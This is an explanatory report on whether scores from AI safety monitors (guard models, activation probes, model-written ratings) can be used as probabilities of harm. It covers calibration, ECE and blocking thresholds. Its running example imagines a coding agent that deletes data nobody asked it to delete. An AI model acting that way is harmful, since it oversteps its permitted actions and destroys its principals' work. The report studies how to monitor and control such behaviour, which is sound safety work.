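# When monitor scores and uncertainty estimates can be used as probabilities of harm

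## Scores, probabilities and expected harm

A safety monitor reads an AI's input, output, actions or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) and gives a number that should indicate how likely they are to be harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can use this number to decide whether to stop a response halfway, send a doubtful case to a human reviewer, or log it for later. It is safer to call the number a score until someone has shown that it is a probability, even though it looks like one because it usually lies between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100.

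The distinction matters once the number enters a calculation. Someone who only wants to inspect the most suspicious cases first needs the scores in the right order. Someone who wants to know how much harm to expect needs the values themselves to be right. Expected harm is the average loss over the cases considered, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. In the simplest setting a case either ends in a harm event, a yes-or-no outcome that somebody has defined in advance, or it does not. If case i has probability p_i of ending in the harm event, and severity L_i is the size of the loss when it does, then the expected total loss over n cases is

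$$p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots + p_nL_n$$

and dividing by n gives the average per case. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that an agent who wants the best average result needs only one thing from an observation: the probabilities of the possible states of the world given that observation. A monitor score can take the place of p_i only if it equals that probability or comes close to it.

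### The running example

Suppose a coding agent carries out 10,000 tasks for a company and a monitor scores each one. The harm event is the agent deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. An engineer later determines from the logs whether this happened. The severity of each deletion is the 15 hours it takes to repair. The monitor gives only three different scores.

| Score | Tasks | Sum of scores | True harm frequency | Harms |
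|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 900 | 90 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 240 | 0.0114 | 114 |

Someone who treats the scores as probabilities would expect 240 deletions and 3,600 hours of repairs, but only 114 deletions occur, and they take 1,710 hours to repair. The mean score is 2.4%, while the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm event occurs, is 1.14%. The lowest score is ten times the true frequency in its group, the middle score is twice the true frequency, and the top score is exactly right. Scaling every score by the same factor to bring the total to 114 would therefore lower the top group's score to 0.285, less than half its true frequency.

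This report refers repeatedly to four operations on these scores. A user can read a single score, taking 0.10 to mean that one such task in ten ends in a deletion. The user can also add or average scores over many tasks, as in the sum of 240. The user can multiply scores when several things must all go wrong, for instance when a deletion happens only if the agent attempts it and two separate safeguards both fail. Finally, a company with several monitors can combine their scores for the same task into a single figure.

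### Fixing the harm event

A probability has to refer to a defined event. A score of 0.10 can be judged right or wrong only after someone has settled what counts as harm, by when it must happen and who decides whether it did.

Ratings of online comments show why the first and last of these matter. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants rated 53% of the comments "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic and 8% very or extremely toxic. The base rate is therefore 47% if the event is "at least slightly toxic" and 8% if it is "very toxic or worse", so no single score can be the probability of both. Participants also disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, so the definition has to say who judges the comment as well as what the threshold is.

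Timing matters as much when a monitor reads a response while the language model is still producing it. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines the event as a finished response that a fixed judge calls unsafe. It estimates the probability of that event at a given point by letting the model continue from there 16 separate times and taking the share of unsafe endings. In the training data for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), each token (a word or piece of a word) of an unsafe response is labelled 0 until the harmful passage begins, and 1 from there on. Suppose a response opens with ten polite words and then, in nearly every continuation, explains how to build a weapon. After the tenth word, the correct value is close to 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second, so the two monitors can give different scores without either being at fault. The sampling method is limited for rare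 harms because 16 yes-or-no judgments give only multiples of 1/16, so a single estimate cannot distinguish 0.01 from 0.001.

Monitor scores often measure something related to harm rather than harm itself. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have substantial consequences. A request for medical advice qualifies even if the advice is excellent. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The score measures the violence depicted in the image, even though the image has harmed nobody.

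Severity scores can also be mistaken for probabilities. In *SHARP* (2026), three language models grade how bad a response is, and the method rescales their severity grades to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 means the harm is fairly serious but doesn't indicate how often it happens, so multiplying the score by a severity would count severity twice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) avoids this confusion by rating likelihood and severity on separate scales from 1 to 7, but a likelihood rating of 6 would still have to be converted to a probability before it could be used to calculate expected harm.

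### What each kind of score is

The commonest source is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It answers with a word, and the score comes from the probabilities of the possible words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write out the usual formula. If z_unsafe and z_safe are the raw values (logits) which the model computes for the two words, then

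$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

This is the probability of the word "unsafe" after discarding every word except "safe" and "unsafe" and renormalising. *TWGuard* (2026) instead reports the probability p of the first word if that word is "unsafe", and 1 − p if it is "safe". Suppose a guard gives "safe" 0.90, "unsafe" 0.05 and all other words together 0.05. For the same model and text, renormalisation yields a score of 0.053, while the second method yields 0.10, nearly double.

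A guard's score is the probability of a particular word coming next in its answer, and how closely that word tracks harm depends on the guard's training. Liu and colleagues gave several guards a single space as the message. The implied probability of "unsafe" was 0.5% for WildGuard, 24.5% for Llama-Guard and 70.6% for the "defensive" version of Aegis-Guard. They also asked Llama-Guard3 to classify blank responses, and the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. In effect, the guard was still scoring the prompt when its task was to score the response. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a milder form of this effect in LLaDA-Guard. Over 250 matched pairs, the guard's probability of "unsafe" was 0.099 higher on average when the same safe response followed an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one.

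A second kind of score is a rating that a language model writes as text. The monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) asks for a number from 0 to 100 and suggests reading it as the probability that an agent behaved inappropriately. The same prompt instructs the monitor to answer 50 if it has "no idea". These two instructions conflict when harm is rare. A monitor that knows only that a task belongs to the running example should answer about 1.

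Written ratings are also coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and each model's three most frequent values covered at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to submit or withhold the answer. In nearly every combination of model and test, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Both studies show that a written percentage need not come from anything like a count of outcomes, but they concern a model's confidence in its own answers to test questions, so they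 are indirect evidence about a monitor that rates someone else's conduct.

Probes need much less compute. A probe is a small classifier that runs on activations the monitored model has already computed. In the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, a learned function turns the activations into a number z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) maps z to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid does this for any real number, so its output can look like a probability without being one. To select the cases on which a probe was most uncertain, McKenzie and colleagues took those with scores nearest the median rather than 0.5, because the probe's calibration (the match between its scores and observed frequencies) was imperfect. Probes also differ in what they detect. Those in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and such a prompt may not lead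 to an attack.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from a verifier, a model that judges work step by step, to predict whether the final answer to a mathematical problem is correct. A ten-step solution therefore has ten scores but one outcome, and the scores alone don't determine which of them, or what function of them, is the probability of a wrong answer. A high score also means the solution is going well, so the scores should fall as that probability rises.

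It can be hard to find out whether a commercial service's scores are probabilities. OpenAI's guide describes each category score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in that category, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier wording that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". But *OpenAI Moderation*, mozilla.ai's documentation for a software package that wraps the service, describes the same scores as calibrated. Liu and colleagues excluded services of this type from their measurements because the scores have no simple interpretation as probabilities.

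### Uncertainty about an answer is not probability of harm

The last family of scores measures how unsure a model is. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists entropy and the variance within an ensemble among the usual sources of confidence scores. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options. It is zero if one option has all the probability, and largest if all options are equally likely. An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question, and its variance is higher when the models disagree more.

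Neither quantity measures harm. Suppose the coding agent gives probability 0.99 to a command that wipes a customer database and 0.01 to a harmless alternative. The entropy of that choice is only 0.08 bits, but the agent will almost certainly delete the database. If the agent instead has to name a temporary file and gives equal probability to eight names, the entropy is 3 bits and the probability of harm is zero. A reviewer who checked the highest-entropy choices first would see the file name before the deletion.

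Measuring a monitor's uncertainty about whether a task is harmful doesn't help either, because the entropy is 0.14 bits whether the monitor puts the probability of harm at 0.02 or 0.98. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language prompts, scores uncertainty and harm separately. Its unsafe score is the probability of the class "unsafe", and it refuses prompts that score 0.43 or more. Its uncertainty score is one minus the probability of the most likely class, and it sends the remaining prompts to review if they score 0.45 or more. A prompt with probability 0.50 on one harmless class, 0.45 on another and 0.05 on "unsafe" would go to review because its uncertainty score is 0.50, even though its unsafe score is only 0.05.

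Uncertainty can still be evidence of error. Schirmer and colleagues tried the probabilities that a model gave to its own words as a substitute for the verifier that needed no extra computation. With a tolerated false-alarm rate (the share of sound solutions flagged) of about 0.3, monitors using the verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, and those using the model's word probabilities caught about half. However, a model may well be unsure about a wrong answer, while an agent that intends to do damage has no such reason to be unsure.

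### Ranking and magnitude

Researchers commonly judge monitors by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the running example, AUROC is 0.937. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Kumaran notes. If the company squares every score, the three values become 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.36, and their sum over all cases drops from 240 to about 46, but AUROC stays at 0.937. If the company takes square roots instead, the sum rises to about 1,262. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore produce almost any forecast of the number of deletions.

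The same gap affects single decisions. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard rule of acting when the probability of the event exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. It proves that ranking metrics, in which the effect of one prediction depends on all the others, cannot in general order predictors by the average loss from such decisions. Suppose a needless review loses the company one hour and a missed deletion loses it 15. The threshold is then 1/16 (0.0625). The 900 tasks in the middle group score 0.10, so the company reviews them all and loses 855 hours on harmless ones. Their true harm frequency is 0.05, which is below the threshold. Leaving them alone would have lost the company 675 hours, 15 for each of the 45 missed deletions.

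## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

The company in the running example would like to read a score of 0.10 as one deletion in every ten such tasks. It may do so if the scores are calibrated. Write S for the score of a randomly chosen task and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 if the harm event occurs and Y = 0 if it doesn't. The average of Y over a set of tasks is then the share of them that end in harm, and calibration is the condition

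$$E[Y \mid S = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that the monitor gives}$$

where E stands for the average and the bar means "among tasks with". Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, put the same condition as a count. If a forecaster predicts rain with probability q on n days, and it rains on m of them, then m has to equal qn, and this has to hold for every q. The running monitor fails the count, since 0.10 × 900 is 90 and only 45 of those tasks end in a deletion. If the company replaces the scores 0.01 and 0.10 by the true frequencies 0.001 and 0.05, and leaves 0.60 as it is, the monitor becomes calibrated. Call the result the corrected monitor.

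### Weaker and stronger conditions

Calibration on average requires only that the mean score equal the base rate, E[S] = E[Y]. Scaling down every raw score until they sum to 114 achieves this, but it makes the top group's score inaccurate, as noted earlier, and leaves the lowest score at nearly five times its true frequency. The scores then give the correct total for all 10,000 tasks but can be badly wrong for any subset of them.

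*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) gives an example of a system that meets some of these conditions but not others. Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time and sorts pupils into high, medium and low risk. The predictions don't match the graduation rates, either for individual predicted values or on average within a risk category. But pupils in the "high risk" category do graduate less often than the others. Similarly, a monitor's "high", "medium" and "low" labels could be sound even if the scores behind them can't be used as probabilities.

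Multicalibration is stronger than calibration. It requires the scores to be right within each of many groups that someone has specified beforehand:

$$E[Y \mid S = s,\ \text{task in group } g] = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every listed group } g$$

Suppose that 300 of the 900 tasks the corrected monitor scores at 0.05 touch a production database and the other 600 touch only test folders. If 39 of the 45 deletions occur in the first group and 6 in the second, the deletion rates are 0.13 and 0.01. The score of 0.05 is calibrated over all 900 tasks, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a similar example of a disease-risk score that is calibrated for the population but not for patients with a certain rare history.

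The strongest condition is that the score equals the true probability of harm given everything known about the case, p*(x) = E[Y | X = x], where X is all the available information, such as the instruction, the files and the agent's plan. A monitor that gave p*(x) would be calibrated overall and within every group that can be defined from X. However, as Gopalan and Hu point out, people observe only outcomes, which are 0 or 1, and never p* itself.

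### The two guarantees

Calibration is much weaker than knowing p*, but it is enough for many decisions. Suppose the company uses a rule κ to choose an action a for each task based on its score, and its loss ℓ(a, Y) depends only on the action and on whether the harm event occurs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) names two guarantees that calibrated scores give in this setting, "no surprises" and "no regrets". Both can be proved by considering each score separately.

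Among tasks with score s, calibration means that a share s have Y = 1 and a share 1 − s have Y = 0. If the company takes action a on all of them, its average loss there is

$$s\,\ell(a,1) + (1-s)\,\ell(a,0)$$

This expression contains only the score and the two losses, which the company knows in advance. "No surprises" therefore means that, whatever rule the company follows, the loss it calculates beforehand equals the loss it later suffers, for each score and therefore for all tasks together.

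To prove "no regrets", let κ*(s) be the action that minimizes the expression at score s. At each score, the action under any other rule κ has an average loss at least as large as that of κ*(s). The same holds after averaging over the scores, so no rule that uses only the score does better than κ*.

Conversely, Gopalan and Hu prove that if trusting the scores is the best policy in every decision task, then the scores are calibrated. Their proof needs only one task, in which the decision maker names a number and loses the square of its distance from Y. Correcting the scores in that task reduces the expected loss by the average squared gap between score and frequency, which is zero only if the scores already match the frequencies.

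### When to block

The most common decision is whether to let a task run. Suppose that blocking costs c, which the company pays whether or not the task was dangerous, and that it always prevents a deletion of severity L. Here Y has to mean "would end in a deletion if it ran", because otherwise the decision to block would itself change the outcome. Blocking loses c. Letting a task with calibrated score s run loses sL on average. The company should therefore block when sL is greater than c, that is, when

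$$s > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a block loses one hour and the harm has a severity of 15 hours, the threshold for blocking is 1/15, or 0.067. The threshold in the earlier review example was 1/16 because a review that caught a real deletion lost nothing, whereas a block loses an hour every time. The general rule used by Schneider and colleagues, which covers both cases, divides the loss from a false alarm by the combined losses from a false alarm and a miss. For blocking, a false alarm loses c and a miss loses L − c (the severity, less the hour that blocking would have lost anyway), so the threshold is c/(c + L − c), or c/L. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 0.1 and getting wet loses 0.9, so one should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.1.

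With the raw scores, the company blocks the middle group because its score of 0.10 is above the threshold of 0.067. It uses 900 hours to prevent 45 deletions that would have taken 675 hours to fix, a net loss of 225 hours. The corrected score of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the company doesn't block the group and avoids this loss. The table includes two other calibrated monitors for comparison. One gives every task the base rate of 0.0114, and the other gives 1 to the 114 tasks that would end in a deletion and 0 to the rest.

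| Scores used | Calibrated? | Tasks blocked | Forecast loss (hours) | Actual loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 1,000 | 2,350 | 1,135 |
| Corrected | Yes | 100 | 910 | 910 |
| Base rate for every task | Yes | 0 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Always right, 0 or 1 | Yes | 114 | 114 | 114 |

Neither guarantee holds for the raw scores. The forecast loss is more than twice the actual loss, and a different rule based on the same three scores would have done better. For the calibrated monitors, the forecast and actual losses match, as calibration guarantees.

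But the three calibrated monitors differ greatly in usefulness. The one that always gives the base rate is calibrated because all tasks get the same score, and the harm frequency among them is the base rate. That score, 0.0114, is below the threshold, so the company blocks nothing and every deletion goes ahead. The company would do better with the miscalibrated raw scores, because they single out the 100 most dangerous tasks. Calibration means that a monitor's scores can be trusted as probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they separate dangerous tasks from safe ones. Simeone uses the same uninformative predictor to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

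### What the proof needs

One assumption in the proof is that the loss depends only on the action and on Y. If deletions in some tasks take far longer to repair than in others with the same score, the average loss can't be calculated from s alone, and a calibrated score is no longer enough to determine the best action.

The other limitation is that the rule uses only the score. A company that also checked which database each task touches would block the 300 production tasks and let the other 600 run. Blocking would take 300 hours but prevent 39 deletions, which would take 585 hours to repair, so the company would save 285 hours. This doesn't contradict "no regrets", which compares the company's rule only with other rules that use only the score. The missed saving is the practical reason to want multicalibration. With scores of 0.13 for the production tasks and 0.01 for the rest, the company's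 rule would have led to the better decision without anyone having to consider the database.

The proof also relies on the outcome being yes or no. In that case any loss whatever can be written as

$$\ell(a,Y) = \ell(a,0) + Y\,[\ell(a,1) - \ell(a,0)]$$

which is a straight line in Y, so the average loss depends only on the average of Y. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, deal with outcomes that are quantities, for which this is no longer automatic. Suppose a monitor forecasts hours of repair instead of the probability of a deletion, and its forecasts are right on average. For one kind of task it forecasts ten hours. Perhaps every such task takes ten hours, or perhaps nine in ten take none and the tenth takes a hundred. If the company's engineers can absorb 20 hours on any one task without trouble, and anything beyond that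 delays a product, the first case costs nothing and the second costs a good deal. The calibrated forecast is ten hours in both.

Finally, calibration's guarantees are about averages. A company that mainly wants to avoid a ruinous month needs to know more than its mean loss, and calibration alone doesn't provide that additional information.

### Decision calibration

A monitor often has to distinguish several kinds of harm, such as data loss, data leaks and unauthorised purchases, so it outputs a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Distribution calibration, the natural extension of calibration to such lists, requires that among all cases with the same list, each kind of harm occurs at exactly the listed rate. This quickly becomes impossible to check as the number of categories grows. A monitor with ten categories that gives its probabilities in steps of 0.1 has 92,378 possible lists, and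 checking each one would require enough cases with that list.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose to check only what matters to the people who use the predictions. They fix a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules. A predictor is decision calibrated for these if, for every loss ℓ and rule δ in the two sets,

$$E[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))] = E[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))]$$

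Here p̂ is the list of predicted probabilities, Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn at random from p̂. The left side is the loss a user would calculate from the predictions alone, and the right side is the loss the user actually suffers. The equation is "no surprises" restricted to the listed losses and rules. When the rules are the best responses to the listed losses, it also implies a restricted form of "no regrets", meaning that a user whose loss is listed cannot gain by switching to a rule that is optimal for another listed loss.

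The definition also helps identify which decisions weaker kinds of calibration can support. Many machine-learning papers check only whether the probability of the most likely class is calibrated, which they call confidence calibration. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the same as decision calibration for one narrow family of tasks, in which the user either names a class or answers "I don't know", with a loss of 1 for a wrong class and a smaller fixed loss for not answering. Suppose a monitor gives 0.90 to "harmless", 0.07 to "data loss" and 0.03 to "data leak". Confidence calibration applies only to the 0.90, so it doesn't help a company that wants to block when the probability of a leak exceeds 0.02.

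Zhao and colleagues' correction procedure is feasible when users choose among a limited number of actions, because the number of labelled cases it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. In their experiments on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the procedure led to better decisions than existing methods.

For yes-or-no outcomes, decision calibration is equivalent to calibration if the list contains all losses and all rules. Calibration implies decision calibration by the argument for "no surprises". For the converse, take a rule that flags only cases with score s, and a loss of 1 when a flagged case turns out harmful and 0 otherwise. The calculated loss is s times the share of cases with that score. The real loss is the share of cases that have that score and end in harm. Decision calibration makes the two equal,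 so the harm frequency among cases with score s is s. Since s can be any score, the monitor is calibrated. Derr and colleagues sort the calibration literature into three types and conclude more generally that all three coincide when there are only two outcomes.

With a short list the equivalence no longer holds, which can be useful. If the company has a single blocking cost and a single severity, its forecast is accurate whenever the scores of the tasks it lets run add up to the number of deletions among them. The distribution of scores within that group doesn't matter, and neither do the scores of the blocked tasks, because the company loses one hour on each of those regardless. But "no regrets" then guarantees nothing, because the only rule on the list is the one the company already follows, so the company would have no assurance that 0.067 was the right threshold.

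### Expected calibration error

No real monitor is perfectly calibrated, so people want to know how far off it is. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between score and frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = E\big[\,\lvert E[Y \mid S] - S \rvert\,\big]$$

In the running example, the gaps are 0.009, 0.05 and 0, and the three groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the tasks. The ECE is therefore 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.0126, or 1.3%. The monitor's scores overstate the total number of deletions by a factor of 2.1, even though an ECE this low seems to indicate good calibration. An error of 1.3 percentage points is small compared with 100%, but for rare harms it should be compared with the base rate, which is only 1.14% here.

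ECE is an average over all tasks, so common cases dominate it. If none of the 100 tasks with the monitor's highest score, 0.60, ended in a deletion, the ECE would rise only from 1.3% to 1.9%. A monitor that gave every task a score of 0 would have an ECE of 1.14%, slightly better than the original monitor's, but the company would then block nothing and lose 1,710 hours instead of 1,135. Schneider and colleagues prove more generally that ECE cannot be relied on to rank predictors by the losses from yes-or-no decisions, for the same reason that ranking metrics cannot.

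ECE is also hard to measure. A calibrated monitor's scores might all lie close to 0.05 but never repeat exactly. Each score then has only one outcome, so the observed frequency at that score is 0 or 1. Comparing each score with its observed frequency gives a gap of about 0.95 for one task in twenty and 0.05 for the others. The average gap is 0.095, although the true ECE is zero. More data doesn't help if every new task gets a new score. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that in general no finite number of cases is enough to estimate ECE. This problem doesn't arise for the monitor in the running example because it has only three scores.

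Another defect of ECE is that a tiny change in the scores can change it a lot. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, half of the cases are always harmful and half never are. A predictor that gives 0.5 to all of them has an ECE of 0. If it gives 0.501 to the harmful ones and 0.499 to the harmless ones, the ECE is 0.499, although the scores have barely changed and are, if anything, slightly better. The common remedy is to sort scores into bins of equal width and compare the average score with the rate of harm in each bin, but here the result depends on the number of bins. With an odd number, both scores fall into the middle bin and the error is zero, while with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is nearly one half. An ECE reported without its binning is therefore hard to interpret.

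### Measures built on decisions

Calibration is meant to support decisions, so one can measure miscalibration by how much worse it makes them. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of a forecaster's rain predictions are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, so the ECE is 0.2. This miscalibration doesn't worsen the decisions of someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, because each forecast is on the same side of that threshold as the true frequency.

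The same happens in the running example when the cost of blocking changes and the severity stays at 15 hours.

| Blocking cost (hours) | Threshold | Loss with raw scores | Loss with corrected scores | Cost of miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.008 | 1,200 | 255 | 945 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 635 | 635 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1,135 | 910 | 225 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |

Miscalibration causes losses only when the threshold falls between a group's score and its true frequency. The loss is largest as the time lost per blocked task approaches 0.15 hours. The company then blocks all 9,000 tasks in the lowest group for almost no benefit and loses up to 1,215 hours.

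Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the outcome of this kind of search over every possible decision task, with any number of actions, once all payoffs have been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is the most that anyone could lose on average by trusting the scores instead of corrected ones. On that scale the 1,215 hours come to 0.0081 per task, so the running monitor's calibration decision loss is at least 0.0081. Hu and Wu also prove that

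$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{calibration decision loss} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

which puts it at no more than 0.025. A low ECE therefore does limit the damage, but the limit is in units of the largest possible loss per case, and for rare and severe harms that can still be a lot.

The two bounds are far apart, and Gopalan and Hu show that both ends of the range occur. If a monitor gives every case 0.50 and the true frequency is 0.55, the ECE is 0.05. Anyone whose threshold is just above 0.50 then makes the wrong choice on every case, and the loss can reach 0.10, twice the ECE. If instead the scores are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high, the ECE is the same, but at any one threshold only the few scores just above it lead to a wrong decision, and the loss is at most 0.0026.

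Calibration decision loss describes what matters to a user better than ECE does, but it has the same measurement problem. By the bounds above, showing that it is near zero would also show that ECE is near zero, and no finite sample can show that in general. Interval-restricted calibration error is a less demanding measure. For each interval of scores, it compares the sum of the scores with the number of harm events, and it takes the largest difference as a share of all cases. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within an interval. If a thousand equally common scores were alternately 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low, the ECE would be 0.02, but no interval would be off by more than 0.00002. Chance fluctuations cancel in the same way, which is why a moderate number of cases is enough to estimate the interval error.

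The interval measure is well suited to blocking decisions because the company's forecast can be wrong only about the tasks it lets run, which are those with scores between 0 and the threshold. For the raw scores, that interval contains 9,000 tasks. Their scores sum to 90, so the forecast is 90 deletions, but only 9 occur. At 15 hours per deletion, the 81 extra deletions in the forecast account for the full 1,215-hour difference between the forecast loss of 2,350 hours and the actual loss of 1,135 hours.

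A small interval error also limits regret relative to corrections that never give a higher score a lower probability. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that the gain from such a correction is at most twice the interval error. For a company that blocks above a threshold, this bound covers every other threshold it might have chosen. It doesn't cover a rule such as blocking at 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.4. They also show that corrections can go up and down, as long as they cross any given level only a limited number of times. Requiring only that the corrections be smooth is not enough, because a smooth curve can cross a threshold any number of times, and the estimation problem returns.

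Smooth calibration error, another alternative, weights the discrepancies by functions that change only gradually with the score. The predictor with 0.499 and 0.501 therefore gets an error close to zero, as intuition suggests, whereas interval error still jumps in that example. But Gopalan and Hu report that a smooth error of ε guarantees only a regret of the order of √ε, and only for users who respond gradually or add some randomness to their choices. An error of 0.01 might then go with a regret of around 0.1. Interval error is more useful than smooth error for a company with a fixed blocking threshold.

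Schneider and colleagues instead average the loss from decisions over a range of thresholds. Some familiar scores already do this. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so half its weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, where blocking is more than half as bad as the harm itself. That is a strange emphasis for a monitor of rare and severe harms. Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing weights to suit the likely uses. Such an average measures a monitor's overall usefulness, so it penalises the base-rate monitor for failing to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, which no measure of calibration does.

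### Whether a single case has a probability

All of these definitions concern groups of cases, but a particular task runs once and either ends in a deletion or doesn't. One could therefore object that "this task has a 5% probability of harm" describes nothing, and that an expected harm calculated from such probabilities has no foundation.

The objection is right that data cannot settle the matter. Each of 900 tasks might have a real 5% chance of going wrong. Or 45 of them might have been bound to go wrong from the start and the other 855 bound to go well, with nothing visible to tell them apart. If no task ever repeats, the records look alike in both cases. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a result of this kind for numerical outcomes. If a test approves a given non-random forecaster with some probability, there is a world in which that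 forecaster is badly wrong about individual cases and the test still approves it with at least that probability.

Expected harm is the same in both worlds. The 900 tasks lead to about 45 deletions in each, and the blocking rule has the same average loss. The proof of the two guarantees uses only the share of harmful cases among those with the same score, not the probability that a single case is harmful.

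Hu and Wu trace the notion of calibration to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. His approach is to test a forecaster on a sequence of forecasts, which gives the numbers meaning without settling what a single-case probability is. One deletion after a score of 0.05 does not refute that score. But if a monitor gives 0.10 to 900 tasks and only 45 end in a deletion, when 90 were expected, the shortfall is about five times the variation expected by chance if the tasks were independent. The scores are then refuted as a group, even though no single score was. The company can apply the same check to any subset of tasks it chooses before the outcomes are known, such as all tasks on production databases.

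Passing the calibration test proves less than failing it. Hu and Wu recount a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about what is coming can still become calibrated in the long run by drawing each forecast at random from a suitable distribution based on past results. This works even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes to prevent calibration. Without the randomness it fails, because the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is at most 0.5 and prevent it whenever the forecast is higher. A good calibration record thus shows that the numbers are safe to use for averages over a sequence like the one tested, but not that the forecaster has any insight into particular cases.

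One task can also have several calibrated scores. A task on a production database gets 0.0114 from the base-rate monitor, 0.05 from the corrected monitor, and 0.13 from a monitor that takes the database into account. Each score is correct for the group of tasks it averages over, so the three don't contradict one another. Zhao, Kim and colleagues warn against reading their guarantee as applying to individual decisions. The 0.13 score is the best basis for a decision about this task, because rules that use more information do at least as well on average. Splitting tasks into smaller groups helps only while each group has enough labelled tasks to estimate a frequency, since the observed frequency in a group of one is always 0 or 1.

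## How close monitor scores come to probabilities, and how they are recalibrated

The true frequencies are given in the running example, but for a real monitor someone has to estimate them from labelled cases. In 2024 Liu and colleagues did this for nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks of user prompts or model responses labelled safe or unsafe. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). The same guard's ECE could also vary widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench's list of harmful requests. On responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which language model wrote the responses.

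These figures measure only confidence calibration, which is how closely a guard's confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are right. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both count as 90% confidence, the first in "unsafe" and the second in "safe", so errors in the two can cancel. Suppose a guard gives 0.9 to 100 texts, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.1 to another 100, all harmless. Its verdicts are right in 180 of 200 cases, which matches the 90% confidence, so the ECE is zero even though both scores are ten percentage points too high. Cancellation can only lower the ECE, so apart from sampling noise, the published values are lower limits on the error in the scores themselves.

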